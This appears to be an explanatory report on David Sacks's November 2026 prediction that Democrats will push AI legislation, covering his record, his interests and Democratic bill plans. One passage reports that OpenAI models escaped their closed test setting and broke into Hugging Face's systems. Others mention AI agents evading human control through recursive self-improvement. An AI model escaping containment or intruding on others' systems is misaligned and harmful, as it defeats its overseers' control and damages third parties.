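# David Sacks's prediction that a Democratic Congress will push major AI legislation

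## What did David Sacks predict, and in what setting?

On November 7, 2026, David Sacks predicted on the All-In podcast, which he co-hosts, that the Democrats who had just won Congress would make a major push for AI legislation. He put the chance at "100%". He expected the push to produce a federal department that approves AI models before companies can release them, and to end in "a surveillance and censorship state" powered by superintelligence.

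Sacks is a venture capitalist who was the White House special adviser on AI and crypto, informally President Trump's "AI czar", until March 2026. He stayed close to the administration after leaving. The headline of a September CBS News interview, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, still identified him as a top Trump adviser on AI. In the interview, he said that fear of the technology was "becoming a panic".

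Democrats won both the House and the Senate on November 3, 2026, and take control when the 120th Congress convenes in January 2027. The prediction is therefore about the two years from that January, and Trump will be president throughout them.

### The podcast and the episode

The All-In podcast's website lists four hosts, Chamath Palihapitiya, Jason Calacanis, David Sacks and David Friedberg, and advertises "insider takes on business, technology, and society". All four made their careers as technology founders and investors. The show also has a political standing that most business podcasts lack. Six weeks before the election, Basu (2026) used the show's name in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* as shorthand for the alliance between Trump's movement and Silicon Valley, which Basu called an unlikely marriage of convenience that had proved durable.

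By November, AI regulation was already a recurring subject on the show. The August 21 episode covered self-regulatory organizations, public opposition to AI, and regulatory capture (when firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage). The previous week's episode included a debate on AI as a nuclear threat.

The November 7 episode was a gloomy post-mortem on the Republicans' election defeat. In *Silicon Valley Podcast Hosts Try to Understand Why Regular People Are Mad*, a hostile review for the technology site 404 Media, Koebler (2026) reports that Sacks complained that "we lost all the podcast bros" and said Republicans depend on alternative media because the mainstream press hates them. Sacks blamed the result on a "narrative around affordability" and maintained that the economy was quite good. The hosts also discussed what Trump could still do to save his legacy.

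The "we" in that complaint shows that Sacks was describing the winners' plans as a member of the losing side, and partisans tend to describe their opponents' intentions as unflatteringly as they can. But he had also spent more than a year as the White House's point man on AI and had good reason to know who in Washington wanted what.

### The exchange

Friedberg, not Sacks, described the most extreme scenario in the conversation, a future in which only the government may use the tools. States treat nuclear weapons in roughly this way, so the idea had come up on the show before.

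Calacanis asked for odds. Sacks answered that it would not go that far, and then laid out the road map he did expect. Democrats would create a federal department of AI. The department would review frontier models and approve them, or not. Once companies needed that approval, regulators would begin to give them "notes" about misinformation and dissenting thought, apparently in the sense in which a studio executive gives notes on a script. Sacks expected a repeat of the COVID era, when by his account the government pressed social media companies to suppress speech, only this time with a far stronger technology in the censors' hands. (How far that earlier pressure went, and whether it was unlawful, is a dispute of its own.)

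The phrases "100%", "notes" and "a surveillance and censorship state", and the order in which the three men spoke, come from the website ZeroHedge rather than a transcript, so it would be unwise to base an argument on the exact wording. Koebler's review independently confirms the episode, its four hosts and its post-election subject, but the remarks about podcast bros and affordability have no bearing on the AI passage.

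Whatever Sacks's exact words on the podcast, their substance is better supported, because he repeated his points about a federal department and speech-policing later that month. He spoke on stage at the TomorrowX Summit in Austin with Antonio Gracias, who runs the investment firm Valor Equity Partners. *The Federal Dept of AI?* (Sundance, 2026), a post on the conservative blog The Last Refuge, reproduced the video on November 22 with its summary and chapter list. According to the summary, Sacks argued that a federal department approving every model would slow America down and enable government pressure on what AI can say. The chapter list shows under a minute on whether such a department should exist, followed by about four minutes on free speech and government pressure.

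The Austin version differs from the podcast version by adding a worry about speed, an economic objection that would apply even if regulators had no interest in speech. It also refers to "every model" rather than frontier models, though whoever wrote the summary may have been imprecise. A rule for every model would cover university projects and small open releases, while a rule for frontier models might affect only a handful of companies.

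### What the terms mean

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The models that meet this definition change as the technology improves, so bill drafters usually set a threshold instead, based on the computing power used to train the model, the cost of training, or the developer's revenue.

Pre-release approval means that a developer may not release a model until a government body has reviewed and cleared it. In the United States, a new drug needs this kind of approval from the Food and Drug Administration before a company can sell it, but a new car does not. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator can force a recall if a vehicle turns out to be dangerous.

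People often confuse approval with testing, and whether Sacks's second claim is right depends on the difference. Independent testing means evaluation by experts outside the company. It may come with a power to block release, or it may only produce a report that the company is free to ignore. The Trump administration finalized its own testing scheme for frontier models in August 2026, but participation is voluntary. The White House had not published the text when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A Democratic bill that made such tests compulsory would be a real change in the law, but it would not create the regime Sacks described unless the government could also block a model's release.

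*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that Sacks himself prefers to discipline AI companies through product liability, under which people sue after a product has harmed them and the prospect of paying keeps developers careful.

Superintelligence ordinarily means AI that far exceeds human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. The Trump administration has recently begun using "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI, as in the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a Commerce Department division that is the subject of PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A censorship state powered by superintelligence could therefore mean one that uses AI of any strength, including systems already on sale, or one that uses much more powerful AI. Sacks's contrast between the social media era and the technology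 to come fits the ordinary sense better.

### Four claims and one number

The statement runs together several things that could be true or false separately:

1. Democrats in the new Congress will make a major push for AI legislation.
2. The push will take the form of a federal department with the power of pre-release approval over frontier models.
3. Officials will use that power to police speech, by pressing developers over what their models say.
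4. The end state is surveillance and censorship, with superintelligence as the instrument.

Sacks's "100%" applied only to his first claim, that Democrats would try to legislate. Calacanis had asked for odds on Friedberg's scenario, but Sacks rejected that scenario and gave the figure for his own, much milder claim. He plainly expected the rest of the road map too, but he put no figure on it. Someone who hears "100%" and "a surveillance and censorship state" in the same short clip could easily think he was giving 100% odds of such a state.

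Being very confident of each claim doesn't justify certainty that all four will come true, and the gap can be large. If the first claim is certain and each later claim has a 70% chance of coming true given the ones before it, the chance of all four is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. With a 90% chance for each later claim, the result is about 73%, and with 50% it is about 13%. These inputs are arbitrary and only illustrate the arithmetic.

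The four claims also don't really form a chain, as Sacks's own precedent shows. Social media companies never needed a federal license to publish, so any pressure officials put on them in the COVID years didn't depend on approval power. Informal government pressure on a private company to suppress or change speech is usually called jawboning, and officials could jawbone AI developers tomorrow without a new department or law. A stronger version of Sacks's point is that a regulator's requests would presumably be harder to ignore if the regulator could hold back a product worth billions. Even in that version, approval power would make jawboning worse but wouldn't be necessary for it.

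Executive departments answer to the president, and Trump holds that office until January 2029. His appointees would therefore be the first to run a department of AI created in 2027. If Sacks fears Democratic regulators in particular, the third claim requires a later Democratic president as well as a Democratic Congress. Either party could exert political influence over the people who examine AI models. The day after the podcast came out, PBS News carried an Associated Press report that staff at the Commerce Department's AI center, formally an independent division, were informally reporting to the White House.

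The fourth claim covers both censorship and surveillance, but the road map includes a step toward censorship only. Controlling what a model may tell its users involves different tools and laws from monitoring what those users do. The summary of the Austin talk also mentions pressure on what AI can say, but not surveillance. The claim about surveillance therefore needs separate evidence.

### A push is not a law

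Even in the first claim, Sacks predicts only a push for legislation. Willing legislators can push by writing bills, holding hearings, putting the subject on the leadership's agenda and perhaps forcing some votes. To enact a law, both chambers must pass the same text, and then the president must sign it or two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override a veto. Democrats could push as hard as Sacks expects for two years and enact nothing, and his "100%" would still have been correct.

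The first claim would also be easy to satisfy, because "major" has no agreed threshold and "AI legislation" covers much more than the approval of models. A big Democratic bill on data centers, for example, would satisfy the first claim but not the second. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reported the day before the podcast that investors had already reacted to the election by selling technology stocks, fearing that Democratic control would slow the building of data centers.

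Irwin and colleagues give good reasons to expect some kind of push. They called the election a "paradigm-shifting moment" for AI policy, in which voters put AI on the agenda, and they expected those voters to judge in 2028 whether politicians had done anything about it. But they also thought the pressure to deliver would probably fracture the Democrats, because many different types of Democrat had won, with little consensus among them. That fits poorly with Sacks's forecast, which requires the party to agree on a particular institution with a particular power.

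AI would also have to compete for time. On November 5 the hosts of Political Gabfest's *Am I Blue?* (2026) were already discussing how the new majorities should divide their efforts between legislation and investigations of the Trump administration. (The same episode took up what ballot initiatives had revealed about voters' feelings on AI, which is some evidence that the subject had reached ordinary politics and not only the people who work on it.)

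### How people received it

There is little reporting on how the clip spread, and the responses to Sacks took familiar positions. Koebler treated the episode as a comedy about four very rich men nearly realizing that the public is angry at people like them, and he answered Sacks's cheerful view of the economy with survey data on Americans who cannot afford to save. His criticism is about the hosts' grasp of public opinion, so it bears slightly on the first claim and hardly at all on the others.

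Unlike Koebler, who was scornful, Sundance responded warmly and called Sacks's concern "very valid". The blog post also expanded the prediction. The video's summary describes an open door to government pressure on what AI can say, but Sundance wrote of a "comprehensive takeover of all information", with regulators marking information itself as approved or disapproved. In Sacks's road map, the department approves models, and control over information comes later, through the notes. Sundance's version omits that intermediate step, which is the one that most needs an argument.

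## How does the prediction fit Sacks's record on AI policy?

Sacks had already said or helped to write almost every part of the November forecast, including the hostility to a federal AI regulator, the fear of official pressure on models' output, and the comparison with COVID. But in June 2026 he feared that mass surveillance would follow from government ownership of AI companies, whereas by November he expected it to follow from government approval of their models.

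### From czar to outside adviser

McKenzie (2024) reported that Trump picked Sacks in December 2024 to fill a new post as "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency and to lead the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). As czar, Sacks was a special government employee, a temporary status that permits at most 130 days of work in any 12-month period.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 was an early product of Sacks's time at the White House. He and Sriram Krishnan, another venture capitalist turned White House adviser, produced it over six months, according to *Silicon Valley’s elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump’s AI Action Plan* (Goldman, 2025). The plan's 28 pages contain more than 90 recommendations, including looser federal and state rules, more data centers and electricity to run them, and easier exports of American technology. All-In co-hosted the launch, a live podcast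 whose guests included Vice President Vance.

On December 11, 2025, Trump issued an executive order on state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). He ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most onerous ones. States with listed laws could lose some federal broadband money. Officials had to consult Sacks about which laws to list and how to use federal grants as leverage. An executive order can't by itself preempt (override) state laws, so Trump also told Sacks and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to draft a recommendation for a federal statute that would preempt conflicting state laws.

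The recommendation, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), came out on March 20, 2026. It would preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" but leave the states their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children. The White House also advised Congress not to create any new federal rulemaking body for AI. It asked Congress to stop the government from coercing AI providers to change content for partisan or ideological reasons, and to give Americans a means of redress when an agency tries. Sacks's White House made these requests more than seven months before his November prediction on the podcast, which included both such a body and such coercion.

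Sacks left the czar post six days later, though Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council* quoted an unnamed senior adviser to the president who said that Sacks would keep his czar duties, and that "David will always be his crypto and AI czar". That last remark sounds more like a compliment than a statement about his job. PYMNTS's *David Sacks Transitions From AI/Crypto Czar to Technology Advisory Committee Co-Chair* quotes Sacks as saying of his 130 days, "We've now used up that time." Bose also reported for Reuters that he was stepping down, and an administration official confirmed it to Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*. In September Trump announced a new AI czar job, and Basu listed Sacks's co-host Palihapitiya among the possible candidates.

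Sacks's correct title since March 2026 is therefore co-chair of PCAST, which he shares with Kratsios. He had already held that position for more than a year. The American Institute of Physics dates his appointment to January 23, 2025, in *President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*. The council makes nonbinding recommendations. It consists of volunteer experts from outside the government, and almost all of the first 13 members were current or former chief executives of big technology companies, as Taylor (2026) reported in *White House Announces PCAST Members*.

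Sacks's informal influence is greater than that title suggests. In May 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the White House enough that officials considered overseeing frontier models before release, including a 90-day review. Sacks and industry leaders objected that three months was a very long time in frontier AI, and according to Basu, Trump then weakened the plan. It became a voluntary framework. Sacks had seen pre-release review gain support inside a Republican White House, and had helped to weaken the plan, about five months before he presented the idea as the Democrats' road map.

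### The case against approval

Scattered over posts, interviews and podcast episodes, his argument comes to something like this:

- Fear of AI has run ahead of the evidence.
- The costs of complying with regulation are mostly fixed, so it favors the largest companies, which is why some of them ask for it.
- Waiting for approval would slow American developers while Chinese developers carried on.
- Control over AI brings control over information, and the government shouldn't have it.
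- A developer that is afraid of its own models can slow down without Washington's permission.

Sacks concludes that Congress should not create an approval body, but not that it should do nothing. In June 2026 he backed "one rulebook" for the country and hoped to get it through a compromise with Congress, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. A Democratic push for a light national standard would be close to what he spent a year working for.

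Sacks made his "panic" remark to CBS News in September, two days after Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly called for more oversight. He had made the same case in June, when he compared AI to climate change as an imminent catastrophe that supposedly requires government intervention but has "very little evidence to support it". To counter fears of mass unemployment, he cited the 172,000 new jobs in May and gave AI much of the credit, though one month of hiring can't show that AI was responsible. He also said he was open to evidence of real problems, and he described Mythos as "at the level of a cyber weapon".

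Much of the argument depends on this premise, because cost and delay are enough reason to reject a safety rule only if they outweigh the harm it prevents. Events in 2026 have made the premise harder to defend. In July, OpenAI models escaped the closed setting in which researchers were running them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). The incident does not prove that an approval body would help, but it gives concern about AI's dangers a factual basis.

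Sacks has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture since at least October 2025, when he said that Jack Clark, one of its co-founders, was pursuing a capture strategy based on "fear-mongering". *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) replies that Clark and Amodei aren't faking their fears. That may well be right, but it doesn't refute the charge, because a rule that a sincere person proposed can still ruin that person's smaller competitors.

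On November 30, when Amodei published proposals for mandatory safety rules, Sacks wrote that big labs with a single family of models can absorb fixed costs, but the "long tail" of small custom models inside businesses cannot. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes the post. Suppose compliance costs a hypothetical $10 million a year. That would be roughly 0.015% of Anthropic's revenue, which was running at about $65 billion a year in August, but half the revenue of a startup with $20 million in sales.

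Amodei had already answered the capture argument in August, when he wrote that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage, and that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training cost. If the exemptions work, the startup in the example pays nothing and most of that argument no longer applies.

Sacks objects to the level of a proposed cutoff, 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations used in training. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts that at about a hundredth of the computing used to train leading models. Companies rarely publish such figures, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the objection is reasonable, and drafters could address it by raising the cutoff. His objection gives no reason to reject a rule that applies only to the few largest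 developers.

Kahn answers that many regulated industries stay competitive. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, all of which comply with food safety rules that big chains find easier to follow. This is a good argument against the idea that regulation always ends in monopoly, but a weaker one against Sacks's actual target, federal preapproval, because restaurants don't need a federal agency to approve each new dish.

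Amodei's exemptions work less well for open models, which anyone can download and modify. On the August 21 podcast, Sacks warned of a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI", as Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026) reported. FINRA is the self-regulatory body that oversees American stockbrokers. Sacks expected a similar body for AI to start with voluntary standards, which would later become law and apply equally to open and closed models. The developer of an open model can't monitor its use centrally or withdraw it after release, and so might be unable to comply however much it spent. Safety advocates argue that open models should be tested before release because nobody can recall them afterward. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open models while dealing with their particular risks, but that goal doesn't show how rules could do both.

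In June Sacks put America's AI lead over China at "six to nine months" and said that an "FDA for AI" could make the United States lose the race. Two months later he called the same sort of agency a "DMV for AI" and predicted long lines of models awaiting tests. He thinks a lost lead would be hard to recover. He told the radio host Hugh Hewitt that the winners in technology races are usually those with the biggest ecosystem of developers and applications, which locks users in. By January 2026 he was warning that even pessimism could make the United States lose the race (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*).

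If his estimate of the lead is right, a 90-day review would use up between a third and a half of it, which is serious. But the loss wouldn't grow with each model. If every American model came out three months late while its developer kept training the next one, the public would stay three months behind where it could have been. The loss would compound only if a rule slowed development itself, for instance by making a lab wait before using a new model to build its successor. Amodei has proposed such a wait. Long queues at an understaffed agency would also lengthen the delay.

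Kahn replies that China regulates AI too, and that some of its rules, on data labeling and on marking AI-generated content, are stricter than American ones. China is therefore not an unregulated rival, but a labeling rule delays companies much less than an approval process does. Sacks's record also complicates his argument, since by Bose's account he presided over a loosening of restrictions on shipments of AI chips to China. One possible defense is the ecosystem theory, that customers who build on American chips stay in the American ecosystem. Still, it is odd to see a threat to America's lead in a three-month review but not in chip sales to China.

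**Control of information.** Sacks wrote in August that "Dario believes frontier AI is too powerful to distribute," whereas his own side thought it too powerful to centralize. In the post that set off this exchange, Amodei had argued that the technology naturally tends to concentrate economic power, because powerful models need enormous amounts of computing to train and run, and that open models only partly change this. If so, keeping the government out would not by itself spread that power. When Sacks describes the danger of officials controlling information, he tends to leave out a remedy that the White House framework points to. Congress could forbid officials to interfere with what models say, and it could do so in the same law that requires safety tests.

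In September, Sacks challenged the labs to stop asking for a slowdown and slow down voluntarily. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) presented the challenge as exposing a bluff. Sacks is correct that the labs can slow down voluntarily. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic delayed the start of training its next model by six weeks.

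The labs' requests for a law may not show bad faith. Suppose two labs would both prefer that they both slow down, but each would rather race than slow down alone and fall behind. Neither will stop for long by itself, so both will ask for a rule that binds the other. Amodei makes roughly this argument when he writes that only a legal mandate can ensure "universal compliance". The labs' behavior fits this explanation, but it also fits Sacks's theory, because a company that wanted protection from competitors would ask for a law too. Telling the two apart requires looking at how the proposed law would affect small competitors, which depends on its exemptions.

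### The surveillance warning in June

Sacks gave his fullest earlier version of the November warning in a post on X on June 5, 2026, after Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government own half of the big AI companies. In *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, Ma (2026) reports that Sacks joked he could almost support the plan as a tax on stupidity, since AI executives had frightened the public with predictions of mass job losses and were now facing the consequences. Sacks then warned that conservatives who feared a central bank digital currency should fear a central government AI even more. He wrote that it could "rewrite history", enforce ideological conformity, watch Americans en masse and make benefits depend on approved behavior. He called the likely result "Orwellian", much worse than the limits on social media during COVID, and compared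 it to a Chinese-style social credit system.

In the June post, Sacks tied the danger of surveillance specifically to the government's taking "direct ownership and control" of AI companies. A government with that power might get access to the companies' systems and the data passing through them. In November he warned of the same outcome but replaced ownership with approval of models before release, a much weaker form of control. An agency that reviews models has no obvious need for that access, and in the published accounts Sacks doesn't explain how approval would lead to surveillance.

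The idea Sacks criticized had support in both parties, including his own. Later on the day of his post, Trump spoke favorably of a federal "partnership" with AI companies that could give the public a stake in them, and administration officials had already held preliminary talks with executives about acquiring shares.

Sacks raised this theme before he made the prediction. In 2025, the news summary site Improve the News ran the headline *David Sacks Says AI Threat is 'Orwellian' Not Existential*. He therefore did not invent the warning after losing an election, which suggests he is sincere, but repeating it is not evidence that it will come true.

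### His earlier forecasts

On March 26, 2026, the day he announced he was leaving the czar post, Sacks said in a Bloomberg Television interview that Congress could pass a bipartisan AI bill within months. He cited a "very good reception" on Capitol Hill and said many Democrats wanted a single national framework, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Tech Adviser Sees Path to AI Bill That Even Democrats Like* (2026). The White House also looked forward to advancing legislation "in the next few months", according to DLA Piper's *White House releases the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

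It didn't happen. The closest thing was a June draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By mid-September lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI, but McDaniel saw no quick path (*Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, 2026). PBS News reported that neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry (*Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, 2026). Some House Democrats wanted to delay the recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News (*As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). At the start of December, VandeHei and Allen still counted no new laws.

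Sacks's "could pass" was wrong as a guide to what Congress was about to do, even if the words allow for the possibility of not passing, and he was as well placed as anyone to know. The one thing he got right was that some Democrats would negotiate over a national framework. That makes the November picture of Democrats moving together toward a federal department look too uniform.

Sacks's predictions about the AI industry have held up better. In August 2025 he said that "Doomer narratives were wrong" because five major American companies were competing closely, whereas pessimists had feared that one model would dominate. He added that this could change, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that he also expected open-source models to check monopoly, and many specialized applications to share the gains that a single superintelligence might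 have captured. Sixteen months later, no single lab dominates, so that part of his prediction has held so far. His dismissal of the "doomers" was premature, because it addressed only the fear of one dominant AI, and within a year he was himself comparing a commercial model to a weapon.

Sacks's August 2026 forecast that voluntary testing would turn into a demand for mandatory rules has also held up quite well. By the end of November, Amodei, the head of an AI company, was asking Congress to require risk assessments and to give the government power to block training or releases. These proposals have not become law.

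Four forecasts are too few to score Sacks's accuracy properly, but they suggest that he judges the industry well and Congress less reliably. That is a reason for caution about what he expects lawmakers to create. His March miss is weaker evidence against his "100%" prediction, because in March he was wrong about whether legislation would pass, and the "100%" covers only whether Democrats will push for it.

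### His investments

Sacks is a partner at Craft Ventures, the investment firm he co-founded in 2017, which has invested in Airbnb, Reddit and the defense company Anduril. Before he took the czar post, he and the firm also held cryptocurrency. They sold more than $200 million of it, at least $85 million of which was his own, according to an ethics memo that Weiss (2025) reported in *U.S. crypto czar’s $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*.

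Questions about Sacks continued after the sale. Reporters at the New York Times concluded that he had helped shape policies that benefited him and his friends in the technology industry, according to KQED's *How Trump’s AI Czar Is Benefiting From Policies He Sets*. Senator Warren's office (2025) published a letter about his temporary status, which comes with looser ethics rules and lets private entities pay an official while he works for the government. The rules are looser because the work is limited to 130 days a year, so the letter treated how many days he worked as an ethics question. Sacks denied wrongdoing. His spokeswoman called the conflict-of-interest story false and said that he had followed the rules for special government employees and that the job had cost him money.

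Sacks also has a political stake. He endorsed a midterm campaign operation of more than $100 million, which Basu says was built to promote Trump's AI agenda and punish candidates who favored tougher rules.

Sacks is a venture capitalist who owns parts of many young companies, so he stands to lose from rules that burden them. His opposition to an approval regime therefore matches his interests. Amodei has at least as much at stake, and on Sacks's theory he would benefit from such a regime. Neither man's interests settle whether a given threshold would hurt startups, which anyone can check against the text of a bill. Sacks's conflict of interest matters more when a listener has to rely on his judgment alone, as with his private sense of what Democrats intend. His stake is a good reason to check that sense against the Democrats' own bills and campaign plans.

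## Are Democrats preparing a major push for AI legislation?

Yes, and they had told reporters so before Sacks's prediction came out. Reuters published the story on November 6, the day before the podcast episode, and Claims Journal ran it as *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Lawmakers, aides and advocates told Reuters that the party would introduce bills to protect consumers from electricity costs tied to data centers, require independent testing of advanced AI systems, and clarify when AI companies are liable for harm.

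Later reporting also indicates that Democrats are preparing a major push for AI legislation. In NPR's *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, published on November 16, McQue (2026) also expected stiff opposition from the Trump administration. By December 4, Democrats were arguing that the rapid growth of AI development required action, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026).

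So Sacks will probably turn out to be right, but "100%" was not a bold forecast, and he gets very little credit for it. Forecasters grade themselves with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If Democrats do push, Sacks scores a perfect 0, and someone who had read the news and said 95% scores 0.0025, which is nearly as good. If they don't, Sacks scores 1 and the other forecaster about 0.90.

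There were signs of a push at least as early as June. PYMNTS's *Democrats Roll Out Wave of AI Bills as Voter Concerns Mount* (2026) reported that a growing number of Democrats were introducing AI legislation. The same week, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that a House Democratic panel, whose members included Ted Lieu of California, was considering which AI policies to take up if the party won the majority.

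Others made riskier predictions than Sacks did. The morning after the election, Hashim (2026) predicted in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Congress would actually pass a strong law on frontier AI in the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models.

### The race for Senate leader

Two days after the election, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer of New York said at an event in Washington that one of his priorities for the next year was protecting consumers from the energy costs of data centers. A bill on that subject might be popular and important, but it wouldn't regulate AI models.

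His position soon broadened, at least in public, during a contest for his job. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland announced on November 12 that he would run against Schumer for majority leader. A week later John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to both men that the Senate was moving too slowly on AI and that the next leader should have a "day-one plan for responsible regulation". In the letter, which Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) released, he asked for policies to support evaluation of AI by third parties, reduce cyber and biological risks, and hold AI companies accountable. He also wanted the Senate to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without much human involvement. (One of his other requests, that Congress examine how to promote competition and open-source innovation, is close to what Sacks says he wants.)

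Van Hollen answered with a plan, described in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026). It would require independent evaluation of the leading companies, hold developers liable for the risks they create, and prohibit recursive self-improvement that could let AI agents evade human control. He also wanted to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which once gave Congress its own technical advice. Schumer's spokesperson replied that Schumer had been working for months with incoming committee chairs on an ambitious AI agenda, and that AI would be "a top priority of the new Democratic majority".

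Senate Democrats chose Schumer as majority leader on December 1, as CBS News reported in *Schumer elected Senate majority leader, defeating progressive challenge from Van Hollen*. Van Hollen had the more detailed public AI plan, but AI was only one of many issues in the race. A spokesperson's promise during a leadership race is weak evidence by itself. But Schumer's colleagues can now hold him to it, and neither candidate thought he could win by promising to leave AI alone.

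Schumer's record suggests what a push under him might look like. When he was last majority leader, he held a series of AI Insight Forums that led to a 2024 roadmap of priorities for Congress. The forums were a visible and fairly serious effort, but the United States still has no general federal law on frontier models. Schumer also supported the CHIPS and Science Act, which became law, but it subsidized the chip industry and did not restrict AI.

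Some commentators on the left doubt that Schumer wants major AI legislation. Duran (2026), in *Will Democrats bail out the billionaires?*, points to members of Schumer's family and former staff who work at AI and technology companies. These connections are a reason to watch him, but they don't show what he will do. Schumer has since announced that he will retire (PBS News, *Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer won't seek reelection in 2028*, 2026). Duran thinks this makes the connections matter more because Schumer no longer has to face voters, but retiring could just as well free him from depending on donors.

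Other Senate Democrats want to go faster or further. Axios reported on November 24 that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly fear that their companies cannot safely release their most powerful models. Mills (2026) collected the reactions in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*. Mark Kelly of Arizona called for independent examiners inside the companies. Brian Schatz of Hawaii said it was "absolutely indefensible" to put the matter off until next year. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who caucuses with the Democrats, wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development immediately.

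On December 6 Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, who is not usually considered one of the party's radicals, told Popli that she also wanted an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models, building data centers and selling powerful chips to China (*Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

Slotkin also proposed a joint House and Senate committee on AI safety, modeled on the one Congress set up in 1946 to oversee nuclear technology. Van Hollen wants a joint committee too. Hickenlooper prefers a Senate select committee, as did Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico before the election (Keith 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). These proposals differ from Sacks's federal department because a congressional committee can write bills and question witnesses but does not license products.

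Senate Democrats now disagree mostly about method. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) described them as debating the best way to set up guardrails quickly in the next Congress.

### The House, hearings and subpoenas

In the House, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts has the most specific plans for frontier models. Her deputy chief of staff told Reuters that she would push for a law under which independent experts evaluate leading models against safety standards, and for another clarifying that companies can be responsible when their AI systems act harmfully. Trahan had already worked on the bipartisan draft in June, so she has some experience writing a bill that Republicans might accept.

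Zoe Lofgren of California, who hopes to chair the House Science Committee, spoke more vaguely of "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation", a phrase almost anyone in the debate could endorse, including Sacks. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, who is in line to lead the Energy and Commerce Committee, has promised a "bold agenda" to "rein in Big Tech", Bracy reports in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*. Greg Landsman of Ohio is planning one "mega" bill on data centers that would combine proposals on electricity costs, water use and secrecy, according to the trade site Broadband Breakfast.

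Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said before the election that Democrats would haul AI chief executives before Congress if the party won the House. Afterward he said the executives should testify under oath. In the Senate, Ed Markey of Massachusetts joked that Democrats would issue so many subpoenas that they would need new forests.

These threats are more credible than any promise to pass a law, because Trump can't veto a hearing. In January, Democratic chairs will gain the power to set hearing agendas, amend bills in committee and issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. In October, Lofgren and other senior House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and report cases in which their AI tools had done things the designers did not intend. The companies could more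 or less ignore that letter while Democrats were in the minority, but from January a committee can compel them to answer. Bracy cites a Politico report that several Washington law firms have started hiring lawyers to help clients deal with the new scrutiny.

In early December, senators questioned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. The Associated Press described bruising questions about chip smuggling and Huang's personal life, and Huang acknowledged that smugglers had taken Nvidia's high-powered AI chips to China. Duran, who has no sympathy for the industry, saw the questioning as a sign of what 2027 might look like.

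The hearing is weak evidence of a specifically Democratic push, because Republicans still controlled the Senate at the time and asked several of the hard questions. On Duran's program, the columnist Wajahat Ali named Tom Cotton, Katie Britt and John Kennedy among those who had broken with Trump over Nvidia. He attributed the break to polls on data centers as well as real concern about China. The hearing was also about exports and Huang's conduct, so it gives little indication of whether the same senators would support safety tests for models.

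### What "AI legislation" could mean

Democrats have been using the word "AI" for quite different projects. The table separates them.

| Subject | What Democrats have proposed or discussed |
|---|---|
| Data centers and electricity | Schumer wants to protect consumers from higher energy costs. Landsman plans a combined bill. Casar and Sanders want a moratorium on new data centers, and Slotkin wants a pause. |
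| Frontier safety | Trahan and Van Hollen want independent evaluation. Van Hollen would ban some forms of recursive self-improvement. Sanders and Slotkin want a pause in development. |
| Liability | Trahan and Van Hollen want companies to answer for harm that their systems cause. |
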